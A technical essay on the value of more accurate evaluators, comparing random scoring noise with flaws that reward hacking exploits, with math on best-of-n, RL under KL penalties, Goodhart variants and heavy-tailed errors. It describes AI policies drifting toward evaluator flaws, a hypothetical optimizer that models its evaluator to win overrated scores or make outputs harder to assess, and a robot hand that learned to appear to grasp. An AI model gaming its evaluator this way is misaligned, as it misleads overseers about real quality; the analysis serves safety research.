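# How much a more accurate evaluator is worth against random error and against an optimizer that seeks out its flaws

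## What does it mean for an evaluator to be more accurate?

AI developers cannot directly measure most of what they want from their systems. Checking whether an answer is helpful, or whether a program is correct on every input, can take an expert hours and is sometimes impossible. Developers therefore rely on an evaluator, which is whatever assigns the score that training or selection maximizes. This proxy score stands in for true value, which is how good an output is by the standard the evaluator should measure. Every evaluator in use makes mistakes, and developers can spend money to make them rarer or smaller by hiring more raters, training a larger reward model or writing more tests. How much true value this spending adds depends on which mistakes it removes and on how much the system being evaluated exploits the ones that remain.

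### Evaluators and the ways of optimizing against them

The oldest kind of evaluator is a human rater, such as a contractor who reads two summaries of a news article and clicks on the better one. This work is slow, so developers often use the clicks to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts what raters would prefer. A bank could use a reward model to score a hundred thousand draft replies from its help chatbot overnight. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions, such as a rubric for marking school essays from one to ten. A test suite is a set of automatic checks, such as whether a sorting program puts each of twenty shuffled lists of names in order.

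Reward models need a little more explanation, since most of the experiments in this field concern them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater chose. The model gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts the model until the predicted probability that answer 1 beats answer 2,

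p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

fits the recorded choices as well as possible. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points means 95%. Nothing in the recipe depends on why the raters chose as they did. If longer answers won more often in the training data, the reward model can learn to score length.

Every kind of evaluator makes mistakes of this sort. An AI judge may reward fluent writing when the task failed, an error that *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures with a false-pass rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that code may pass all the available tests and still fail on inputs that the tests omit. A flaw is a kind of output that the evaluator scores far above its true value, and reward hacking means raising the proxy score through a flaw instead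 of by doing the task well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats wordiness, flattery of the user and tampering with the evaluator as different ways to exploit the same difference between proxy score and true value.

The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the model, which is called the policy in this setting. The evaluator scores a batch of the policy's outputs, an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and the updated policy produces the next batch. Developers usually maximize the average proxy score minus a penalty for the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as a KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another).

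The same distance can be used to compare the strength of the two methods. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). OpenAI, describing work from the GPT-3 period, reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true value began to fall. Best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples per question to go as far. The comparison is rough because, as OpenAI also found, a nat of best-of-n and a nat of reinforcement learning do not produce the same improvement.

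### Four measures of accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the correct order. Malik and colleagues use a harder variant in which the evaluator must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. In their mid-2025 results, the best reward model averaged 84.1% over six domains, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an AI judge, averaged 79.5%. In mathematics, however, the judge scored 89.8% and the reward model 77.6%, so which evaluator is more accurate can depend on the questions even when the measure is the same.

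An evaluator's accuracy can also depend on which answers it scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed collection of outputs, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model to whatever the current policy produces, and its accuracy may differ between the two. Pairwise accuracy also ignores the size of score differences. An evaluator that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best answer in best-of-n, but Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning against it can be extremely slow if its scores for the likely outputs are too close together.

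Three other measures matter for what follows. Error variance is how widely the evaluator's errors scatter around their average. The second measure is the number of flaws, and the third is worst-case error, the largest amount by which the evaluator overrates or underrates anything. An evaluator can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. The table shows an invented example with the true values of six answers to a factual question. Answer D is fluent but cites sources that do not exist. The original evaluator makes small errors on several answers and a large one on D. One team works only on removing the small errors. A second team leaves them alone and fixes the flaw behind the large error with a patch, which is a change to the evaluator that removes one flaw.

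| | True value | Original evaluator | Small errors removed | Flaw patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Answer B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answer C | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Answer D (invented sources) | 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Answer E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer F | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| *Pairwise accuracy* | | 53% | 80% | 60% |
| *Error variance* | | 7.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| *Number of flaws* | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
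| *Largest error* | | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| *True value of the top-scoring answer* | 9 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Removing the small errors raises pairwise accuracy from 53% to 80%, but the evaluator still picks answer D. The patched evaluator ranks only 60% of pairs correctly, yet it picks an answer worth more than twice as much as D. A benchmark that reports only pairwise accuracy would rank the first team's evaluator higher.

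With six answers, the flaw noticeably raises the error variance, but in a test set of a thousand answers it would barely do so. One error of size 7 would add about 0.05 to the variance, and an answer that the evaluator wrongly ranks first would put at most 0.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. An evaluator can therefore reach 99.8% pairwise accuracy and still have the flaw.

Real reward models show a milder form of the same trade-off. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of an existing benchmark in 28 ways that should not change the correct ranking, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and changing the format. In the benchmark's mathematics questions, the correct answer always came in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The researchers then trained a reward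 model to give similar scores to paraphrases. It was less accurate than a standard model on ordinary chat questions (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on the altered questions (82.6% against 78.3%). Which model is better depends on whether the outputs it will score resemble the benchmark.

The number of flaws is probably the hardest of the four measures to know. Moya and colleagues prove that when an evaluator only accepts or rejects answers, as a test suite does, no amount of data from training against it can reveal whether some accepted answers are wrong, because the data would be the same either way. Someone has to check accepted answers by other means.

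### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed this problem before computer scientists did. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks.

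The slogan covers several mechanisms. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated four of them in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more precisely.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the score is an imperfect proxy for true value. If the score is true value plus noise, selecting for a high score selects partly for high value and partly for lucky noise, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team will be better than a random one, but not as good as it would be if ability rose in step with height. Garrabrant judged this to be by far the most benign of the four kinds of Goodhart, and also the hardest to avoid, since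 it appears wherever proxy and goal differ. He advised still choosing the option with the highest score, which remains the best bet, and using proxies more tightly correlated with the goal where possible. A more accurate evaluator provides such a proxy, so it directly reduces this kind of error.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal, which knows which score will decide the outcome and acts on the difference between that score and true value. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two main forms. In the first, the agent already has a goal that the evaluator's owner does not know about or does not guard against, and it makes high scores serve that goal. They connect this form to Campbell's law, which holds that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more decisions rest on it. In the second, the owner creates the incentive, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story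 of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. Rewarding a policy for its score looks more like the second form. Garrabrant had much less to recommend against adversaries in 2017. He thought one could keep the proxy secret, but he did not expect that to work against a very capable opponent.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes outputs into an unusual region where the usual relation between score and value no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that does not affect value, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

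### Three optimizers

The adversarial variant is defined by an agent and its aims, which leaves open where ordinary machine learning belongs. Three cases need separate names.

Best-of-n from a fixed model is blind sampling, because the evaluator's flaws don't affect which outputs are drawn. The flaws matter only when a drawn output happens to exploit one. If one output in 10,000 exploits a flaw, the samples include such an output about 0.16% of the time in best-of-16 and about 63% of the time in best-of-10,000.

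Reinforcement learning can drift toward flaws without anything in the system representing them as flaws. Moya and colleagues work this out for an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Training maximizes the probability of acceptance, and that quantity is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in which a change to the policy's parameters most increases the (log) probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively, and q for the share of errors among accepted answers. Under idealized, noise-free training, q grows exactly when

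(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and with the directions held fixed it increases with q. Errors influence the updates in proportion to how common they already are, so once the policy has begun to exploit a flaw, it tends to exploit it more. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor errors over correct answers, and if it is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks. Drift toward flaws is therefore a tendency that depends on the policy at a given moment, and it may not continue.

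Another kind of optimizer has some model of its evaluator and produces an output because it expects the evaluator to overrate it. Only this kind is adversarial in the strict sense. How much current AI systems behave this way is an empirical question. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an optimizer could arise without anyone intending it, because a search through a large enough space of possible systems will find some that pursue adversarial strategies. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a capable enough agent would also spend effort making its outputs harder to assess, which would reduce the evaluator's quality.

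The value of a better evaluator depends less than one might expect on whether the policy deliberately aims at flaws. Suppose an evaluator has ten flaws, all equally rewarding to exploit and all within the policy's reach, and a developer patches nine. A policy that drifts for long enough will exploit the tenth, just as a policy that aims at it will. The two cases can differ when a flaw is out of reach. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces, so a flaw that no sampled output triggers stays harmless, but an optimizer that models its evaluator might work out where the flaw is.

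### Gap, shortfall and marginal value

Two quantities measure the harm from an evaluator's mistakes. The gap is the selected output's proxy score minus its true value. The shortfall is the true value of the output a perfect evaluator would have selected minus the true value of the one actually selected. In the table, the original evaluator picks answer D, with a gap of 10 − 3 = 7 and a shortfall of 9 − 3 = 6. The patched evaluator picks answer C, and both figures drop to 2. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the shortfall called policy regret, which compares a policy trained against the proxy with one trained in the same way against the true standard.

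The gap can shrink while the shortfall stays the same. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that a correct statistical discount removes the predictable disappointment. The gap then averages zero. But the discount adds no information about which option is better, so the choice often stays the same, and then so does the shortfall. Developers care about the gap if they want honest forecasts and about the shortfall if they want good outputs.

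Spending decisions depend on marginal value, the extra true value from one more unit of spending on the evaluator. If the two teams in the example had equal budgets, the one that removed the small errors gained nothing, and the one that patched the flaw gained 4 points.

Two claims about the marginal value of accuracy are at issue. The first is that when an evaluator's mistakes are random noise, shrinking them narrows the gap roughly in proportion, so each improvement helps. The second is that when a system seeks out the evaluator's remaining mistakes, fixing them may change little until very few are left.

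## How much does less error buy when the error is random noise?

Suppose a company's chatbot drafts 100 replies to a customer's question, a rater scores each one, and the company sends the reply with the highest score. The rater has no consistent bias, but she skims some replies and misreads others, so her scores are too high or too low at random. This kind of error is the easiest to analyze, and a few lines of algebra show how much true value the company gains by reducing it.

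### The value of the winning output

Let V be a reply's true value minus that of the average reply. Assume that V is normally distributed with variance s², and that the rater's error is independent of V and normally distributed with mean zero and variance e². The proxy score S is V plus the error. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance s² + e².

The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, m, is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best-of-n winner's expected score is m standard deviations above the average score, a margin of m√(s² + e²).

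Part of that score is luck. To separate the luck from the value, take V − aS for some number a. Its covariance with S is s² − a(s² + e²), which is zero when a = s²/(s² + e²). For normal quantities like these, zero covariance means independence, so V − aS averages zero whatever the score is. The expected true value of a reply with score S is therefore aS, which means that a is the share of the score that is real on average, and the rest is noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same result in its discussion of regressional Goodhart.

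Multiplying the winner's expected score by a gives its true value, and the remainder is the gap:

true value = s²m / √(s² + e²)

gap = e²m / √(s² + e²)

A perfect evaluator would obtain sm, and the shortfall is sm minus the true value above. The table gives the results for s = 1 and n = 100, rounded only at the end of the calculation.

| Noise variance e² | True value of the winner | Gap | Shortfall |
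|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row the noise is as large as the real differences between replies, and half of the winner's score is luck. Even so, the company gets about 71% of the improvement it would get with a perfect rater.

### What "in proportion" means

Halving the noise variance removes a larger share of the gap when there is little noise. When e is much smaller than s, the square root in the formula is close to s and the gap is close to e²m/s, so halving the variance roughly halves the gap, as the step from 0.1 to 0.05 in the table shows. When e is much larger than s, the square root is close to e and the gap is close to em. The gap is then roughly proportional to the noise's standard deviation, and halving the variance removes only about 29% of it.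 With s = 1, for example, lowering the noise variance from 100 to 50 lowers the gap from 25.0 to 17.6. Between these extremes, a 1% cut in noise variance lowers the gap by 1 − e²/(2(s² + e²)) percent, or 0.75% when noise and true value vary equally.

True value follows a different pattern. Starting from a noise variance of 1, successive halvings add 0.27, 0.20, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04. The gains shrink because the winner is already close to the best reply available. When the evaluator is very noisy, the first halvings add less than later ones. Halving the variance from 16 to 8 adds 0.23, while halving it from 4 to 2 adds 0.33, because the score is almost all luck at 16 and still mostly luck at 8. The gain per halving starts to shrink only once the noise variance is down to two or three times s².

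A developer can therefore get quite different impressions of the same spending, depending on the measure. Reducing the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the gap but makes the winning reply only about 2% better.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts found this gap when they compared investments. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an option chosen for its high estimated value is worse than its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

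If three investments are all worth exactly zero and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the one with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. With thirty such investments the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The formulas above give the same numbers when s = 0, since the true value is then zero and the gap is em.

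The curse weakens as the true values of the three options move apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that at a separation of one standard deviation of the noise, the average disappointment drops from 0.85 to 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time instead of 33%. At a separation of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22 at a separation of one, so the curse fades more slowly than they first reported.

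A simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, provides a check on the formulas. It ranks 30 imaginary charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or about 25% above its true effect. With m ≈ 2.04 for 30 draws, the formulas give an average gap of 46 lives. The ratio of the gap to the true effect is always e²/s², which is 25% here.

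The curse affects the estimate more than the choice. Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the optimizer expects too much from its decisions but isn't making bad ones. Smith and Winkler correct the estimates with a statistical discount of the kind described earlier. They combine each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule, which in the normal model means multiplying every score by its real share. If the noise is the same for every option, the ranking doesn't change.

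The ranking does change if the evaluator is noisier about some options than about others. In a second simulation, titotal gave half of the charities errors four times as large as the rest, without making them better or worse on average. The highest estimate came from one of these uncertain charities 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the uncertain charities saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate. Multiplying each estimate by the share of its group's variance that reflects real differences between charities, 0.8 for the well-studied ones and 0.2 for the uncertain ones, did better still. An AI judge that is much less reliable on long technical answers than on short ones would create the same problem, and a developer who knew this could improve its choices without making any single score more accurate.

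Even specialists apparently still seldom correct for the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science*, and all but two used an evaluation method whose results the curse makes too optimistic.

### From pairwise accuracy to noise

Developers rarely know their evaluator's noise variance, but they often know its pairwise accuracy. The model connects the two. Draw two outputs at random and consider the difference in their true values and the difference in their scores. Both are normal, with correlation r = s/√(s² + e²). The evaluator ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Wen and colleagues write the probability of this as an integral and solve it numerically, but a standard result about two correlated normal quantities gives a simpler form:

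accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The result can be explained geometrically by drawing two lines that cross at an angle θ whose cosine is r, and an arrow from the crossing point in a random direction. The positions of the arrow's tip along the two lines behave like the two differences. They have opposite signs when the arrow falls into either of two wedges of angle θ, which happens with probability θ/π. The accuracy is therefore 1 − θ/π, which equals the expression above.

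The real share of any score advantage is r², which is exactly one half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. The match between accuracy and real share at 90% is a coincidence, as the 75% case shows.

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the score | True value, best of 100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.77 | 7.34 |
| 70% | 35% | 1.47 | 2.79 |
| 75% | 50% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 80% | 65% | 2.03 | 1.07 |
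| 90% | 90% | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 98% | 2.48 | 0.06 |

Ten more points of accuracy are worth 0.70 to an evaluator at 60%, but only 0.12 to one at 90%. At high accuracy, the gap scales with the square of the share of misranked pairs. Going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves that share, which cuts the gap to about a quarter of its size.

These figures are derived from the model's assumptions, not measured on real reward models. Developers should be careful about putting a benchmark score into the formula, because it assumes that both outputs in a pair are random draws from the pool the evaluator will later choose from. An evaluator with the same amount of noise will score higher on a benchmark that pairs good answers with obviously bad ones. Noise in the benchmark's own labels lowers the score. If the labels come from a single rater who judges 75% of pairs correctly, a perfect evaluator would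 agree with only 75% of the labels. Wen and colleagues also found that reward models of similar accuracy could behave quite differently under optimization, which a model with only one kind of error cannot explain.

### More raters, and the errors they share

The most direct way to reduce noise is to average several raters' scores. If k raters make independent errors, each with variance e², their average has error variance e²/k. The noise variances of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 in the first table correspond to one, two, ten and twenty such raters. The second rater adds 0.27 to the true value of the winning reply, while the tenth adds about 0.01. Once the share of misranked pairs is small, halving it takes roughly four times as many raters.

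Raters also make some of the same mistakes. Suppose a panel scores answers to medical questions. Each member misreads a sentence now and then, but all of them overrate answers written in a confident tone. Averaging removes the misreadings and leaves the effect of tone untouched. If the shared error has variance c² and each rater's own error has variance e², the average has error variance

c² + e²/k.

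The next table compares two panels of raters, again with s = 1 and the best of 100 answers. Each rater's error has a variance of 1. In one panel the raters' errors are independent, and in the other a fifth of the variance comes from the shared bias toward confident answers.

| Raters | True value, all error independent | Gap | True value, one fifth shared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
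| 2 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 2.45 | 0.12 | 2.25 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 0 | 2.29 | 0.46 |

A panel of unlimited size whose raters share a fifth of their error is exactly as accurate as five independent raters. A panel of twenty such raters is about as accurate as four. For the panel of twenty, spending on ways to reduce the shared error, such as instructions that warn about tone or a medical reference to check answers against, could easily improve accuracy more than adding another twenty raters.

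The same arithmetic applies when a developer asks one AI judge to score an answer ten times and averages the results. Averaging reduces the judge's random variation between runs but leaves any mistake it makes every time. Using different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may be substantially correlated, and they also cite a case of shared human error in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More raters watching the same footage would probably have been fooled too.

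Correlated errors aren't always harmful. titotal notes, following Smith and Winkler, that the optimizer's curse is smaller when the options' errors are correlated. If a lenient rater gives every answer one point too many, the extra point cancels when she compares them. Her choice stays the same, and only the gap between the chosen answer's score and its true quality grows, by one point. Tone is different because it varies from answer to answer. If the raters all score confident answers too high, that shared error can change which answer is chosen.

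### Why more selection never lowers true value in this model

Under these assumptions, an output with score S has an expected true value of aS, where a is greater than zero. Any method that selects on the score alone therefore gets an average true value of a times the average score, so the two averages rise together. With a noise variance of 1, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raises the winner's average true value from 1.77 to 2.72. The gap between the winner's score and its true value grows by the same amount, so the developer's forecast becomes less accurate even though the output improves.

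Developers can make up for noise by drawing more samples. When the noise variance is 1, roughly tripling the number of samples improves replies as much as halving the variance. When the variance is 0.1, drawing about 120 samples instead of 100 has the same effect as halving it. Which option is cheaper depends on the prices of samples and raters, but drawing more samples leaves a larger gap.

An idealized form of reinforcement learning follows the same rule. Suppose training only changes how often the policy produces the outputs it could already produce, and finds the highest average score for a given KL divergence from its starting point. The formulas for true value and gap then hold with √(2·KL) in place of m. At 10 nats this is about 4.5, so if true value and error have equal variances, the average output would be 3.2 standard deviations better than before training. True value would keep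 rising as KL divergence grew, but OpenAI saw it begin to fall at around 10 nats. Gao and colleagues concluded from similar declines that normally distributed noise cannot be the full explanation.

The model assumes that error is independent of true value. This may not hold, but the model tolerates a fair amount of dependence. For example, a cautious teacher who marks every essay between five and seven overrates the bad ones and underrates the good ones, but still ranks them roughly correctly. If errors and true values remain jointly normal, the winner's true value is smr, where r is the correlation between score and true value, so selection helps as long as r is positive. Selection does harm if better outputs tend to get lower scores, which could happen if raters prefer flattering mistakes to unwelcome corrections.

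The model also assumes that the evaluator's errors don't affect which outputs appear. Noise that is independent from one rating to the next satisfies this assumption even in reinforcement learning. If a rater misreads different replies every day, the policy can't learn to produce the replies she will misread, and her errors slow training but mostly average out over thousands of updates. But if an error recurs whenever a reply contains a certain phrase, the policy can learn to use that phrase, and the distribution of errors on its outputs then changes.

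The remaining assumption concerns the tails, or how often very large values occur. With normally distributed noise, an error inflates a score by more than five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million draws, so a very high score is far more likely to combine good value with moderate luck than to come from one enormous mistake. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula for the real share also holds approximately for noise of other shapes, provided that true value is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range. But titotal warns that long-tailed errors should make the curse worse, and selecting for high scores picks out exactly the outputs where the tails matter.

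## What if the errors are rare but very large?

Real evaluators may make huge errors more often than the normal distribution predicts. Suppose one in 10,000 of the chatbot's drafts contains a stock phrase that the company's reward model overrates. Such a draft is only average, so its true value is 0 on the scale used so far, but it scores 20. The other drafts follow the normal-noise model, and their true values have a standard deviation of 1.

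### One overrated draft in 10,000

The drafts come from a fixed model, so nothing in this setup looks for the flaw. But an ordinary draft would have to be about 14 standard deviations above average to score 20, so an overrated draft wins whenever the sample contains one. The winner's average true value is therefore the value from the normal-noise formula times 0.9999ⁿ, the chance that n drafts include no overrated one. The table compares noise with a standard deviation of 1 and of 0.1, again rounding only at the end. The last column shows what a patch would add if the company left the noise at 1.

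| Drafts | Chance that an overrated draft wins | True value, noise 1 | True value, noise 0.1 | Gain from cutting the noise | Gain from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.53 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.76 | 2.47 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.07 | 2.92 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.10 |

Cutting the noise multiplies the winner's true value by 1.41 in every row. But at either noise level, true value peaks near 1,000 drafts and then falls, and at 100,000 drafts it is almost zero, so multiplying it adds very little. The company would be right to spend everything on reducing noise if it generates ten drafts, but with 10,000 drafts the patch is worth about four times as much as cutting the noise.

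Cutting the noise, however, raises pairwise accuracy from 75% to about 97%, while the patch raises it by at most about 0.005 percentage points. Error variance is somewhat more informative, because the flaw adds 0.04 to it, which would be noticeable once the ordinary noise variance is down to 0.01. But a test set of 1,000 random drafts has a 90% chance of containing no overrated drafts.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same result. A policy that produces only overrated drafts has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, from its starting point, and its average score is 20. A policy that diverged just as far through ordinary improvement, at the higher noise level, would have an average score of about 6.1 and an average true value of about 3.0. A KL penalty lowers both scores by the same amount, so training on the penalized score favors the first policy, whose drafts are worthless.

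### Light and heavy tails

Real errors come in many sizes, and what matters is how quickly the larger ones become rarer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a quantity X heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0,

which means that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution has a light tail. Heights and fortunes show the difference. If two people's heights add up to four meters, both are probably about two meters tall. If two people own ten billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

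A score is the sum of true value and error. Suppose a draft scores 10, and both parts are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A true value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 70 billion times as likely as an average draft, with a true value of 0, and an error of 10. Suppose instead that true value is still normal, but the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³. An error of 5 is now only 16 times as likely as an error of 10, while a true value of 0 is about 270,000 times as likely as a true value of 5. The draft is therefore almost certainly an average one with a huge error.

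Kwa and colleagues formalize this in two theorems about selecting only outputs that score above a rising threshold. Both assume that error is independent of true value. If the error has a light enough tail, such as a normal distribution's, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average eventually falls back to that of unselected outputs, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The second theorem requires a slightly stronger condition than the definition of heavy-tailed above, but the usual examples, such as power laws, meet it.

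In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how well the score tracks true value among the top-scoring outputs, also assuming that true value and error are independent. If both are normally distributed, the correlation falls very slowly toward zero as selection gets stricter, which they call weak Goodhart. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no difference. If the error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises true value and then lowers it, and the correlation among the top outputs becomes negative, which they call strong Goodhart.

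The correlation turns negative because power-law errors overshoot a high minimum by more, on average, than a low one. A bad output needs a larger error than a good one to pass the same threshold, so the bad outputs that pass tend to have the highest scores.

Under their rule of thumb for such errors, a developer whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with true value should keep about the top half of outputs, and no fewer. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too pessimistic when true value, like the error, has a power-law tail. In one of their examples, the rule set the limit at one output in 256, but selection began to do harm only at about one in four million. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring outputs.

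### Why a KL limit may not help

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep the policy among outputs the reward model can score accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely when the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The construction moves a small share q of the policy's outputs to scores above a high threshold. If the starting policy produced such outputs with probability p, the new policy's KL divergence from it is roughly q·log(q/p). Suppose the starting policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Moving 1% of outputs above a threshold of 1,000 adds about 15 points to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.16 nats. Moving one output in 100,000 above a threshold of a million adds the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.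 With an exponential tail, adding even 10 points by moving 1% of outputs would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

If true value is light-tailed, it can barely change at such small distances, so the policy gets an enormous score and is no better than before. This result does not require the error to be independent of true value. It also does not show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence will more likely both grow, which might still improve true value. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence, because once the score is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare hacks more extreme than by maintaining the quality of everything else it does.

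A different distance measure closes this loophole. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily. For the two policies above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about log(q²/p), or 11.5 and 18.4 nats, compared with KL divergences of 0.16 and 0.0003. For a broad family of heavy tails (though not power laws), they prove that limiting this divergence also limits the average proxy score, and they bound the score's growth under best-of-n. Neither bound concerns true value, and the chatbot example shows that best-of-n can pick a worthless output even when the proxy score doesn't grow uncontrollably.

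### When the errors depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors can make strict selection fail if their size depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that judges very good and very bad outputs perfectly but is noisy about middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none is heavy-tailed. Middling outputs with large positive errors still come to dominate the top scores, because excellent outputs are much rarer. They report that the average true value of the selected outputs falls to 0 under extreme selection. The limit in their example should be 1, because the best middling outputs need the smallest errors to score highly, but stricter selection still stops finding excellent outputs.

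El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can make the average true value of the selected outputs fall without limit. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are heaviest for the worst outputs. A developer who measured only the average and variance of the errors would find the evaluator equally reliable for good and bad outputs.

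Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, separate the effect of dependence between true value and error from the effect of tails. If the two are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, selection keeps helping, as in the normal-noise model. They call this benign Goodhart because the score's correlation with true value among the top outputs still goes to zero. They reserve "strong" for cases where true value falls to its minimum, a stricter use of the word than in the 2024 paper. In their example, the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when true value is low, and true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is a single constructed case, but it shows that the harm from selection doesn't depend only on the weight of the tail.

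### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings could have fitted either a heavy or a light tail. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. The best string it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would use more than 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

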